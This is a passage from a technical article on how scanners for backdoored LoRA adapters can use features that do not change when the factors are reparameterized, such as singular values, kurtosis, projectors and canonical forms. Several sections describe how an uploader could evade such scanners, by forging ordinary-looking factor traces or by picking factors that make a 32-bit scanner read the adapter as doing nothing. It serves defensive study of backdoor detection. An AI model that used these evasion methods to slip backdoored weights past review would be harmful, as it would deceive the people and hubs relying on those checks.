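Adam does not have this symmetry, because it treats each entry separately. Suppose one row of B's gradient is (2, 1). The simplified Adam ignores the sizes and steps along (1, 1), apart from the overall minus sign. If the factors are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient row becomes (2.12, −0.71) and the step is along (1, −1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from (1, 1). Adam does commute exactly with permutations and sign changes. For other rotations, the symmetry is at best approximate, and how closely it holds in real LoRA training has to be measured.

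The initialization has the same symmetry. If A₀ has independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, then QᵀA₀ is as likely as A₀ for any rotation Q. Gradient descent from these two starting points produces the same model, stored in factors that differ by Q. All rotations of a trained pair of factors are therefore equally likely.

The conserved matrix is close to −δI in every run that uses the same initialization scale. For a given full-rank update, fixing the matrix at −δI determines the pair up to a rotation. So when developers follow the same recipe, the pairs they could plausibly publish for a given update differ almost entirely by rotation. This argument assumes idealized training and holds less closely under Adam. It also applies only within an orbit, and different seeds normally give different updates as well.

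By this argument, the norms and singular values in the table should be fairly stable across untouched files, because rotation does not change them. The mean entry of B should be mostly noise, and its sign should be positive or negative with equal probability, because Q and −Q are equally likely. Cosine similarity is unchanged by every rescaling in the table but not by the rotations that training produces. A network trained on raw factors, such as the simplest of the models that Putterman and colleagues compare, would have to learn from examples that all these rotations are equivalent.

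Freshly trained adapters are therefore also a poor test of a scanner's robustness to reparameterization, because they cover rotations but hardly any rescaling or general mixing.

### Optimizers that ignore the factorization

The dependence on M is a problem for training as well as scanning. Yen and colleagues show that if B starts 10 times larger and A 10 times smaller, leaving BA the same, gradient descent makes B's contribution to the change in BA 100 times smaller and A's 100 times larger. With Adam, B's contribution is 10 times smaller and A's is 10 times larger. They call an optimizer transformation-invariant if it makes the same change to BA from every equivalent pair, and argue that methods that rescale gradients entry by entry, as Adam does, cannot have this property in general.

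Riemannian preconditioned LoRA achieves it by multiplying the gradients by r×r matrices:

δB = −ηGAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ and δA = −η(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀG

If (BM, M⁻¹A) replaces (B, A), the M⁻ᵀ in B's gradient cancels the Mᵀ in the new (AAᵀ)⁻¹, and δB becomes δB·M. Likewise, δA becomes M⁻¹δA, so the pairs remain related by M and their products stay equal. BᵀB has no inverse while B is zero, so a program needs a safeguard at the start. According to Yen and colleagues, this method performed worse than Adam because it lacked momentum and adaptive step sizes, and ScaledAdam, the version that added Adam, lost the invariance.

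Their own optimizer, LoRA-RITE, keeps both. It splits each factor into perpendicular unit vectors and an r×r matrix of magnitudes, then computes gradients that depend only on the space the vectors span. It adapts the step sizes with r×r matrices and re-expresses its running averages in the new vectors whenever they change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 55.5% with LoRA-RITE, 48.4% with Adam, and 50.6% with Lamb, which is invariant only to a common scale. LoRA-RITE also adapts its steps differently from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of invariance. *AltLoRA* (2025) proposes another invariant method with momentum.

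With an invariant optimizer, the path of the update BA doesn't depend on the factorization, but the file still contains one particular pair of factors. If a developer starts with A₀ ten times larger, the final model is identical, but the stored A is ten times larger and the stored B ten times smaller, which lowers the log-ratio by 4.605. Raw statistics can therefore differ between two files for the same model even if nobody altered either file after training.

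*ODELoRA* (2026) makes the product of the factors imitate full fine-tuning as closely as possible. Because this leaves the factors themselves undetermined, it adds a balance condition to choose one pair. The balance between the factors in an adapter trained this way reflects that condition.

### Evidence of training and evidence of behaviour

A raw-factor statistic mixes evidence about what the adapter does, which comes from the update, with evidence about how someone produced the file, which comes from the pair's position on its orbit.

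Statistics of the raw factors can give useful evidence of how a file was produced. Recompression by SVD stores an A with orthonormal rows, so AAᵀ = I is a sign of that procedure. If BᵀB − AAᵀ has a clearly positive eigenvalue, the file probably did not come straight from small-step gradient descent starting at B = 0. The small deviations of A₀A₀ᵀ from δI depend on the random seed, so under near-ideal training they could help link files made with the same script and seed. These checks take little compute and don't require running the model, and many attackers may not bother to disguise their factors. A hub could reasonably use an odd result to decide which files to test first.

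Statistics of the raw factors cannot establish whether an adapter is backdoored, however. Two files with the same update on the same base model behave identically, so a scanner that calls one backdoored and the other benign is wrong about one of them. Legitimate merging and conversion tools also leave unusual factors. And if the poisoned adapters in a scanner's training set were trained for longer than the benign ones, or with a different learning rate, the scanner may learn to recognize those settings instead of the backdoor. It would then flag benign adapters trained with those settings and miss backdoored ones trained without them.

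An attacker can also choose the trace. For any full-rank update, the attacker can set δ to the value that ordinary training would give, calculate a pair of factors that satisfies BᵀB − AAᵀ = −δI, and upload that pair without retraining. An unusual trace is therefore a reason to test a file sooner, but files with ordinary traces still need to be tested.

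## Features that do not depend on the factorization

Two full-rank pairs with the same product always lie on the same orbit, so an invariant feature of full-rank factors can depend only on BA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the geometric version of this result, in which shrinking each orbit of full-rank pairs to a single point produces exactly the set of rank-r matrices.

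Designing an invariant scanner is therefore a matter of choosing which properties of BA to measure. Singular values are widely used and take little compute, but they discard almost all information about where the update acts. Other features keep some of that information.

### Why the product is enough

Using a general result by Dym and Gortler, Putterman and colleagues show that on any compact (closed and bounded) set of full-rank factors, an invariant feature that is continuous in the factors is also continuous in the products BA. A large enough neural network that takes the entries of these products as input can therefore approximate the feature as closely as desired. The result does not guarantee that training will find such a network from a few hundred examples.

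A classical theorem of algebra gives a sharper result for polynomials. Every polynomial in the entries of B and A that stays the same for every M is a polynomial in the entries of BA, as stated in *When are the natural embeddings of classical invariant rings pure?* (Hochster, Jeffries and colleagues, 2022).

The proof is harder for higher ranks, but for r = 1 it is short. Let B have entries bᵢ and A have entries aⱼ. Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c multiplies a term with p b's and q a's by c^(p−q). If the polynomial stays the same for every nonzero c, it can contain only terms with p = q. Each b in such a term can be paired with an a, so the term is a product of entries of BA. For example, b₁b₂a₁² equals (b₁a₁)(b₂a₁).

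Some invariants depend only on the product BA even though they are written in terms of the separate factors. An example is det(BᵀB)·det(AAᵀ). M multiplies the first determinant by det(M)² and divides the second by the same number, so the expression stays the same. It equals the product of the squared singular values of BA, which is 4 in the 2×2 example. The similar-looking ‖B‖·‖A‖ is not invariant.

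The theorem on polynomials does not require full rank. When the factors are rank-deficient, other invariant features can depend on more than the product BA, but only if they are discontinuous. For an untrained module (0, A), choosing M = cI leaves B at zero and shrinks A towards zero as c grows. An invariant feature has the same value for every c, so if it is also continuous, its value at (0, A) equals its value at (0, 0) for any A. A similar argument works for every rank-deficient pair. The argument does not apply to the projector onto the row space of A, because that projector is discontinuous at zero. The rows of A/c span the same space however large c is, but the rows of a zero matrix span only the zero vector.

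### Computing the singular values from the factors

The core matrix gives the SVD of BA without forming BA. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, and Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, use the same procedure:

1. Compute the QR factorization B = Q_B R_B, where Q_B is d_out×r and R_B is r×r.
2. Compute the QR factorization Aᵀ = Q_A R_A in the same way.
3. Multiply the small matrices to get the core matrix, C = R_B R_Aᵀ.
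4. Compute the SVD of the core matrix, C = ÛΣV̂ᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values of BA. Multiplying them by s gives those of ΔW.
5. If the scanner also needs directions, compute U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

The procedure works because BA = Q_B C Q_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and the columns of U and V are still perpendicular unit vectors. According to Han and colleagues, its operation count grows as (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, while forming BA takes about d_out·d_in·r operations. For a 4096×4096 matrix and r = 16, that is about 2.1 million operations compared with 268 million, ignoring constant factors.

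For the transformed factors in the 2×2 example, with rows (2, 2), (0, 1) and (1, −1), (0, 1), the small matrices are:

```
R_B = | 2  2 |    R_Aᵀ = |  1.41  0    |    C = |  1.41  1.41 |
      | 0  1 |           | −0.71  0.71 |        | −0.71  0.71 |
```

The rows of C are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1, so its singular values are 2 and 1. The original factors give the same singular values but a different core matrix, diag(2, 1). B and BM have the same column space, but QR generally produces different perpendicular axes for it. A classifier that read the entries of C directly would therefore still depend on the factorization.

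### The shortcut through BᵀB and AAᵀ

The squared singular values of BA are also the eigenvalues of the r×r matrix BᵀB·AAᵀ. A reparameterization turns this matrix into Mᵀ(BᵀB·AAᵀ)M⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. For the transformed example:

```
BᵀB = | 4  4 |    AAᵀ = |  2  −1 |    BᵀB·AAᵀ = | 4  0 |
      | 4  5 |          | −1   1 |              | 3  1 |
```

The result is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 4 and 1. The singular values of BA are their square roots, again 2 and 1. The diagonal entries add up to 5, the squared Frobenius norm of BA, so a program that needs only the norm doesn't have to compute the eigenvalues.

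This shortcut avoids QR, which can be slow. *Thermal Radiation Transport with Tensor Trains* (2025) uses a version of it for physical simulation because QR was the bottleneck in its solver. But *Parallel Algorithms for Tensor Train Arithmetic* (2020) describes such methods as needing less computation and being less accurate. They lose accuracy because, as *On some orthogonalization schemes in Tensor Train format* (2022) points out, the condition number of a matrix like BᵀB is the square of B's. If B's condition number exceeds one over the square root of the working precision, the computed BᵀB has no usable inverse. The limit is about 10⁸ in 64-bit arithmetic and, by the same rule, about 4,000 in 32-bit.

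An uploader can push a file past the 32-bit limit without changing what the adapter does. In the 2×2 example, let M have the rows (1, 4096) and (0, 1):

```
BM = | 2  8192 |    M⁻¹A = | 1  −4096 |
     | 0     1 |           | 0      1 |
```

Even a 16-bit file stores these numbers exactly, and their product is exactly diag(2, 1). But the bottom-right entry of BᵀB is now 67,108,865, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 67,108,864, and the top-left entry of AAᵀ is 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216. With both roundings, BᵀB·AAᵀ is exactly zero, so a scanner that relied on this product would report that the adapter does nothing. QR in the same 32-bit arithmetic still gives 2 and 1 to within about 0.001. In 64-bit arithmetic both methods handle this file correctly, and a hub scanner can easily run QR in 64-bit because the matrices are thin.

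### Size and concentration

Most published summaries of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure either the size of the update or how much a few directions dominate it. The table gives common formulas and their values in the 2×2 example. These values are the same for every M. In the entropy formula, pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all singular values.

| Feature | Formula | Value | If s doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
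| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 2 | doubles |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 2.24 | doubles |
| Nuclear norm | Σσᵢ | 3 | doubles |
| Share of the largest | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.667 | no change |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.637 | no change |
| Effective rank | e to the power of the entropy | 1.89 | no change |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.25 | no change |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.47 | no change |

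The size measures require the scale s and tend to be larger for larger matrices. Lelle therefore divides the Frobenius norm by √(d_in·d_out), which gives the root-mean-square entry of BA and makes modules of different shapes easier to compare.

The concentration measures don't depend on s. An update with only one nonzero singular value has a share of 1, an entropy of 0, and a rank of 1 by all three rank measures. If all r singular values are equal, the share is 1/r, the entropy is ln r, and the three rank measures equal r.

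Between these extremes, the measures can disagree widely. Suppose a rank-16 update has one singular value of 1 and fifteen of 0.1, perhaps one learned direction and fifteen of noise. The stable rank is only 1.15 because squaring shrinks the small values. But the small values make up 60% of the sum, so the effective rank, which is based on entropy, is about 10. A scanner that uses effective rank is therefore much more sensitive to training noise than one that uses stable rank.

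The two groups of measures reflect different ideas about backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the update, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response may dominate the update. Lelle tests for both concentration and an unusually large update. Lelle's third hypothesis, that a backdoor affects A and B unequally, has no invariant counterpart, because an uploader can freely set the balance between A and B.

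A feature that is invariant to M can still change under padding. Extra columns and rows that leave BA unchanged add zeros to the list of singular values. These zeros do not affect the formulas in the table, but they change any average over the list. For example, Pitzalis and colleagues also use the excess kurtosis of the singular values, which is their kurtosis minus 3. It is −2 for the list (2, 1) and −1.5 for the list (2, 1, 0). A scanner can avoid this discrepancy by dropping the zeros or by always using a list of the same length.

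An update of zero needs a separate rule, because the concentration measures would divide zero by zero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add a small constant to the denominators. This prevents the error, but the result for a module with a zero update does not measure concentration.

### What singular values discard

A rank-16 update to a 4096×4096 matrix has 130,816 degrees of freedom, and the singular values account for 16 of them. The rest describe the update's input and output directions.

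The simplest information that the measures in the table lose is the sign of ΔW. They are the same for ΔW and −ΔW, which have the same singular values because the SVD can absorb the minus sign into U. The two updates can still produce different outputs. Suppose the base matrix W₀ is the identity and ΔW = diag(2, 1). For the input (1, 0), the adapted layer returns (3, 0) with ΔW and (−1, 0) with −ΔW. Putterman and colleagues note that negating one factor, which turns ΔW into −ΔW, can completely change what a model does and ruin its performance.

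Singular values also contain no information about direction. The rank-1 update with rows (12, 9) and (16, 12) has the singular value 25, and so does the update with rows (0, 25) and (0, 0), which uses only the second input and changes only the first output. In a language model, one such update could teach a writing style and another could install a backdoor. If their singular values match in every module, no classifier that uses only singular values can tell them apart, however much training data it has.

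Such a classifier can still work if the backdoors it is meant to detect usually change the size or concentration of the update. Singular values may be the best evidence for some questions. Putterman and colleagues found them the most useful input for estimating how many images an adapter was trained on.

### Why the axes of the update have meaning

Multiplying ΔW by a rotation P on the left and a rotation Q on the right leaves its singular values unchanged. It is tempting to treat these rotations like M and ignore them too, but they change the model. M and its inverse meet inside the adapter and cancel. P and Q act where the adapter meets the base model, and nothing there cancels them:

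W₀x + PΔWQx is generally different from W₀x + ΔWx

The base model is frozen, so the uploader cannot compensate for a change in ΔW by changing the neighbouring layers. Each output of a given module goes to the same place in the base model whichever adapter is used. The entries and directions of ΔW are therefore evidence about behaviour, unlike the entries of B and A.

This evidence is comparable only between adapters for the same base model. The fifth coordinate need not represent the same thing in two separately trained models, even if their matrices have the same shape. So there is little reason to expect a classifier trained on the entries of Llama adapters to work on Qwen adapters. Singular values don't depend on the choice of axes, although their typical sizes may still differ between models.

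### Entries and attention heads

The entry of ΔW in row i and column j is s times row i of B times column j of A. A program can calculate one entry with about r multiplications. If it needs all the entries, it can form ΔW a few rows at a time.

The usual summary of ΔW's entries is their kurtosis, which is 1.63 for diag(2, 1). Rotating both the input and output axes by 45 degrees turns this update into the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which has the same singular values, 2 and 1, but a kurtosis of 1.00. So the kurtosis of ΔW's entries contains information that the singular values lack, and unlike the kurtosis of B's entries, it is the same for every M.

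Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how well each feature separates backdoored from benign adapters on its own, averaging over the four attention projections. For each feature, they used whichever direction, high or low, separated the groups better. On Llama-3.2-3B, kurtosis reached an AUROC of 0.979, while the best feature based on singular values, the share of the largest singular value, reached 0.800. On Qwen2.5-3B the two were nearly equal, and on Gemma-2-2B entropy reached 0.823 and kurtosis 0.786. The advantage of kurtosis may therefore be specific to one model or to the way these adapters were trained.

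The base model also divides some of the axes into groups. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096 outputs of the query projection are split among 32 attention heads, with 128 outputs each. Pitzalis and colleagues take the rows of B for one head, B_h, and compute the singular values of B_hA. They keep 16 values per head, or 512 for a projection with 16.8 million entries. M cancels in B_hA as before, so the values are invariant. They show how strongly an update affects each head, but not which directions it uses within the head.

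They also add the query and value updates together and compute the singular values of the sum. Joining the factors side by side makes this cheap:

B_qA_q + B_vA_v = [B_q B_v][A_q; A_v]

The result is invariant even if the two modules have different M's. It is hard to interpret, though, because queries help determine which positions the base model attends to, while values determine what information is passed on from those positions. Adding the fifth query output to the fifth value output combines two numbers with unrelated roles.

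### Column and row spaces

B's column space contains every direction in which the update can change the layer's output. A's row space contains the input directions to which it can respond. An invariant way to record these spaces is to use projectors, matrices that keep the part of a vector inside a space and remove the rest:

P_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ and P_A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

*LoRA-Muon* proved that M cancels in both. For example, if B is the column (3, 4), P_B has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and doubling B doesn't change P_B.

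A projector for a 4096-dimensional space has almost 17 million entries, but a program rarely needs them because P_B equals Q_BQ_Bᵀ, and the thin matrix Q_B from the QR factorization is enough. A program can compare the column spaces of two rank-r adapters by computing ‖Q_BᵀQ_B′‖²_F / r, where Q_B′ belongs to the second adapter. The result is 1 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random 16-dimensional spaces in 4096 dimensions, it averages about 0.004.

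Projectors have two drawbacks as evidence of a backdoor. They weight a direction of pure noise the same as the one that carries most of the update. Also, A usually changes little from its random initialization, so its row space may depend more on the random seed than on the training data. Features that are invariant to the arbitrary choice of M can still depend on the seed and other accidents of training.

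When the factors are rank-deficient, as in the untrained module, projectors built from them can depend on the factorization. Building the projectors from the singular vectors of BA that have nonzero singular values makes them depend only on the product.

### Singular vectors

The SVD writes the update as a sum of components σₖuₖvₖᵀ, ranked by their strength σₖ. Each component responds to inputs along vₖ and adds a multiple of uₖ to the output. If the singular values are distinct and nonzero, each component is invariant, but uₖ and vₖ can change sign together, so a scanner needs a sign rule before it can compare these vectors individually.

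Kim showed that the components stored in the file can be arbitrarily large, but the kth singular component of BA always has norm σₖ, so deleting it changes BA by exactly that amount. Singular components are therefore a better basis for judging which parts of an update matter, though a component with a large σₖ has little effect on behaviour if real inputs rarely point along vₖ.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a singular vector to look for the attacker's chosen output, "HACKED". They take the leading output direction, u, of the update to the output projection in layer 21, convert it into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and record how high the first "HACK"-like token ranks in the top 20. This conversion depends on the frozen axes, because a rotated vector would give different tokens. It also depends on the sign, because the tokens that score highest with u score lowest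 with −u. A low position for "HACK" would not show that an adapter is safe, because later layers can transform the signal before it affects the output.

### Alignment with the base matrix

The base matrix W₀ has singular vectors of its own, and a scanner can measure how much of the update lies along the strongest of them. Let the columns of U₀ and V₀ be the first k left and right singular vectors of W₀. The share of the update's squared norm that lies within these directions is

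‖U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀‖²_F / ‖ΔW‖²_F

Suppose W₀ = diag(5, 1) and k = 1. The share is 80% for the update diag(2, 1) but only 45% for the version with both axes rotated by 45 degrees. A program can compute the numerator from s(U₀ᵀB)(AV₀), in which M cancels, without forming ΔW. The SVD of W₀ takes a lot of computation, but a hub needs to do it only once for each matrix of each base model.

Alignment may matter for backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite work by Luong and Chen (2026) that links the persistence and removal of backdoors to the strength and alignment of low-rank updates. But their own detector doesn't measure alignment with W₀, so its results don't test this feature.

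Like projectors and kurtosis, this share is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. A scanner that needs the sign can use U₀ᵀΔWV₀ itself, whose entries change sign with the update. Computing either feature requires the weights of the right base model as well as the adapter file.

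## Choosing one standard pair of factors

A scanner can also remove the freedom in the factors by replacing each pair (B, A) with one standard pair, the canonical form, and passing that pair to an ordinary neural network. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, define this step, canonicalization, as a map that sends every pair on an orbit to the same pair on that orbit. The standard pair still multiplies to BA, so it keeps the signs and directions that singular values discard.

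The table shows the rows of B that each of four rules produces for three files of the 2×2 example: the original factors, the factors transformed by the M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the original factors rotated by 45 degrees. A successful rule gives the same B for all three files.

| Rule | Original | After M | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced factors | (1.41, 0), (0, 1) | (1.41, 0), (0, 1) | (1.41, 0), (0, 1) |
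| Orthonormal columns | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.89, −0.45), (0.45, 0.89) |
| Identity block | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Alignment to the original | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2.79, 0.46), (0.58, 0.81) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |

### Balanced factors

The balanced form splits each singular value equally between the two factors. If BA = UΣVᵀ is the SVD, the standard pair is

B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ

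A program computes U, Σ and V from the core matrix, then multiplies column k of U and row k of Vᵀ by √σₖ to get the standard factors B and A. Both BᵀB and AAᵀ then equal Σ. For the example after M, the core matrix gives U = V = I and Σ = diag(2, 1), so both standard factors are diag(1.41, 1), and their product is still diag(2, 1).

Among all pairs with the same product, this one has the smallest possible ‖B‖² + ‖A‖². In the example the sum is 5 + 2 = 7 for the original file, 9 + 3 = 12 after M, and 3 + 3 = 6 for the balanced pair. The proof is one line, in which the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries:

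σ₁ + … + σᵣ = trace(UᵀBAV) ≤ ‖UᵀB‖·‖AV‖ ≤ ‖B‖·‖A‖ ≤ (‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)/2

For the balanced pair, ‖B‖² and ‖A‖² both equal the sum of the singular values, so every inequality becomes an equality. Weight decay penalizes ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², so it slowly pushes the factors towards balance.

A general method is to choose the point on each orbit that minimizes some "energy". *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) points out that when a group's elements can be arbitrarily large, as in GL(r), the energy may have no minimum on some orbits. For example, rescaling an untrained module (0, A) can shrink A towards zero but never make it zero. The paper's solution is to add the limit points to each orbit. For LoRA, this makes (0, 0) the standard pair for every untrained module, and the SVD formula gives the same pair. This pair is not on the original orbit, but it has the same update, which is enough for a scanner.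 The balanced form also handles padding, which only adds zero columns to B and zero rows to A.

Two ambiguities remain. Reversing the signs of uₖ and vₖ together gives another valid SVD. If several singular values are equal, applying the same rotation to their left and right singular vectors does too. For example, if BA is the identity, B = Q and A = Qᵀ satisfy the formula for every orthogonal Q.

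### Orthonormal columns

A rule based on the QR factorization takes less computation than one that uses an SVD. A program computes B = QR, stores Q as the new B, and stores RA as the new A. For a full-rank B, this is a reparameterization with M = R⁻¹. If B and BM both have orthonormal columns, then MᵀM = I, so the remaining freedom is exactly O(r). At r = 16, the rule removes 136 of the 256 degrees of freedom and leaves the 120 that belong to O(16).

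In the table, the first two files agree only because this M is upper triangular, which QR absorbs. The rotated file gives a different B. This is a serious weakness for a scanner, since files developers produce with the same recipe should differ mostly by rotation.

*Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization* describes the classical remedy, which is to make the other factor triangular. Here a program would rotate the pair until the first r columns of A form an upper-triangular block with positive diagonal entries. If the block is invertible, this determines the pair completely. The paper also describes a three-factor form, UPVᵀ, in which a symmetric positive definite P replaces the diagonal Σ. This form does not require ordering the singular values, but it again leaves the O(r) ambiguity.

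The rule does not give a unique pair when B lacks full rank, because B then does not determine every column of Q. For example, if B = 0, any choice of Q gives a valid pair (Q, 0), so two files with a zero update can have unrelated factors.

### An identity block

A third way to standardize the factors is to turn a chosen r×r block of B into the identity. Let B₁ be the first r rows of B. If B₁ is invertible, setting M = B₁⁻¹ gives

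BM = BB₁⁻¹ and M⁻¹A = B₁A

The first r rows of the new B are the identity, which leaves no sign or rotation undetermined, and the new A is the first r rows of BA. The remaining rows of the new B hold the coefficients that express the other rows of BA as combinations of those r.

B₁ may be nearly singular, in which case a small change in the update can greatly change the standard factors. For example, when r = 1, B = (0.001, 5) and A = (4, 3), the standard B is (1, 5000) and the standard A is (0.004, 0.003). Changing the first entry of B to −0.001 changes the update by about 0.04% of its norm, but the standard B becomes (1, −5000). If that entry is zero, the standard pair is undefined.

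Choosing other rows doesn't solve the problem, because for any r rows, some full-rank B has a singular block there. If a program instead picks the best-conditioned block for each adapter, two similar adapters might have their identity blocks in different rows, and a classifier could not compare their entries directly.

### Alignment to a template

Procrustes alignment rotates each pair until it is as close as possible to a fixed template pair, (T_B, T_A). Putterman and colleagues choose the template at random from their training set and find the orthogonal Q that minimizes

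‖BQ − T_B‖² + ‖QᵀA − T_A‖²

Rotation does not change the norms of B and A, so minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing trace(QᵀN), where N is the r×r matrix BᵀT_B + AT_Aᵀ. The solution takes two steps:

1. Compute the SVD N = XSYᵀ.
2. Set Q = XYᵀ, and use BQ and QᵀA as the standard pair.

The trace equals trace(S·YᵀQᵀX). Since YᵀQᵀX is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the singular values in S. Choosing Q = XYᵀ makes YᵀQᵀX the identity, and the trace then equals that sum.

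If the uploader first rotates the factors by some P, N becomes PᵀN and the solution becomes PᵀQ, so the aligned pair stays the same. Putterman and colleagues prove this for almost every pair, assuming that N has distinct singular values, but Q is unique exactly when N is invertible, even if N has repeated singular values. When r = 1, N is a single number and Q is its sign, so a tiny change to an adapter almost perpendicular to the template can flip the sign.

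Alignment does not remove scaling. Putterman and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approximates ‖B‖. Switching to the equivalent pair (aB, A/a) multiplies the classifier's output by a, because no rotation can undo the change in the norm. The last row of the table shows the same failure with a general M. The aligned B has a norm of 3, compared with 2.24 for the template, although both files contain the same adapter.

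Balancing the factors first fixes this, because all balanced pairs with the same update differ only by a rotation. If BᵀB = AAᵀ, then

(BBᵀ)² = B(BᵀB)Bᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ = (BA)(BA)ᵀ

so BBᵀ depends only on the product, and the same reasoning applies to AᵀA. Now stack B on top of Aᵀ to form one tall matrix Y. The four blocks of YYᵀ are BBᵀ, BA, its transpose and AᵀA, all of which the update determines. *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries* (2021) states that two full-rank matrices with the same YYᵀ differ exactly by an orthogonal matrix. Procrustes alignment can then remove that rotation, and the combination handles all of GL(r) for almost every full-rank pair.

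### Choosing the signs

The balanced form with r distinct nonzero singular values has 2^r sign choices. At r = 16, one module has 65,536 choices, and an adapter with 64 modules has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸.

The simplest remedy is a rule for choosing signs, such as making the entry of each uₖ with the largest absolute value positive and changing the sign of vₖ to match. This takes almost no computation and works with any classifier, but it is unstable when the largest absolute values are nearly tied. For example, it leaves (0.71, −0.70) unchanged but turns the nearby vector (0.70, −0.71) into (−0.70, 0.71).

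The same SVD software can return different singular vectors for two files with the same product BA. Suppose r = 1, B = (3, 4) and A = (4, 3), and the software always makes the diagonal of R positive in QR. It returns u = (0.6, 0.8). If the uploader negates both factors, the core matrix is still 25, but the software returns u = (−0.6, −0.8). The sign rule must therefore apply to the final vectors. Han and colleagues' network for reading adapters, W2T, takes each uₖ, vₖ and σₖ as input. They use a fixed convention for the routine, the order of the singular values and the signs.

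They tested the result by applying 30 random reparameterizations at each of several strengths. With canonicalization, the network's internal representation of an adapter hardly changed, and its predictions remained consistent. Without it, both deteriorated sharply. In another experiment, they predicted facial attributes from adapters trained on celebrity photographs. Replacing the canonical components with flattened raw factors lowered accuracy nearly to the level of networks that take raw factors as input. This replacement also removed the division into components, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of canonicalization alone.

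The alternative to a sign rule is a classifier that ignores signs. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, designed such networks for eigenvectors, which have the same ambiguity. For an adapter, a network φ could process each component twice and add the results:

φ(uₖ, vₖ) + φ(−uₖ, −vₖ)

This sum is the same for both signs. It needs only 2r = 32 evaluations per module, not 65,536, because each component has an independent sign. The two vectors must change sign together, because a network invariant to the sign of uₖ and the sign of vₖ separately would give the same output for ΔW and −ΔW.

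Ignoring signs removes the instability at ties, but it requires about twice as much computation in the first stage, limits the choice of network, and does not address rotations among equal singular values.

### Nearly equal singular values

Exactly equal singular values are rare in trained adapters. Nearly equal ones cause trouble too, as two updates that differ only slightly show:

```
first update  = | 1.001  0     |    second update = | 1      0.001 |
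                | 0      0.999 |                    | 0.001  1     |
```

Both have the singular values 1.001 and 0.999. The norm of their difference is 0.002, or 0.14% of the norm of either update. But the singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, and those of the second lie at 45 degrees to them. With the signs that bring them closest together, the balanced factors are approximately:

```
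first B = | 1  0 |    second B = | 0.71  −0.71 |
          | 0  1 |               | 0.71   0.71 |
```

The difference between these has norm 1.08, which is 77% of the norm of B. The jump would be just as large if the gap between the singular values and the change in the update were both a million times smaller.

For an update with diagonal entries 1 + g and 1 − g and off-diagonal entries e, the singular vectors turn by an angle θ with tan 2θ = e/g, so the angle depends only on the ratio of the change to the gap. If g is 0.5 and e is 0.001, θ is about 0.06 degrees, so well-separated components are stable. In a real adapter, singular values are most likely to be crowded together among the small ones, which mostly reflect training noise. W2T weights components by their singular values when it combines them, so these small ones have less influence. An uploader could also deliberately bring two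 large singular values close together, though a bigger adjustment would be more likely to affect the adapter's behaviour. Han and colleagues' test does not cover such changes, because it keeps the update fixed.

### Why every rule must jump somewhere

Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalization exists for O(d) acting on d×n matrices when n is greater than d, but that one does exist when n is at most d. They assume a compact group. GL(r) is not compact, since it contains cI for arbitrarily large c, so the theorem does not apply directly to LoRA factors.

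The conclusion still holds for GL(r) whenever r is smaller than both d_out and d_in, and the proof is shorter. Suppose a continuous rule sends each full-rank pair (B, A) to a standard pair (BM, M⁻¹A), where M depends on the pair.

1. For full-rank factors M is unique, and it equals (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ times the standard B. It therefore varies continuously with the pair, and so does its determinant.
2. Let N be the diagonal matrix that reverses the sign of the first component. The pair (BN, N⁻¹A) is on the same orbit, so it must have the same standard pair. Its matrix must then be N⁻¹M, whose determinant has the opposite sign to that of M.
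3. Because d_out is greater than r, the first column of B can turn smoothly into its negative by way of a direction perpendicular to all the columns. The first row of A can do the same, because d_in is greater than r. This path leads from (B, A) to (BN, N⁻¹A), and the factors have full rank all along it.
4. Somewhere on the path the determinant of M must pass through zero. But M is always invertible, so its determinant is never zero, and no such rule can exist.

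If d_out equals r, a continuous rule exists for full-rank factors. B is then square and invertible, so M = B⁻¹ gives the pair (I, BA). This is why the identity block works well in the 2×2 example. Ordinary adapters have a rank far below both dimensions, so this exception rarely applies to them.

Hazewinkel (1978) studied this question for systems described by three matrices in *On the Nonexistence of Continuous Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems*. A change of coordinates transforms two of these matrices, the input and output matrices, exactly as M transforms A and B.

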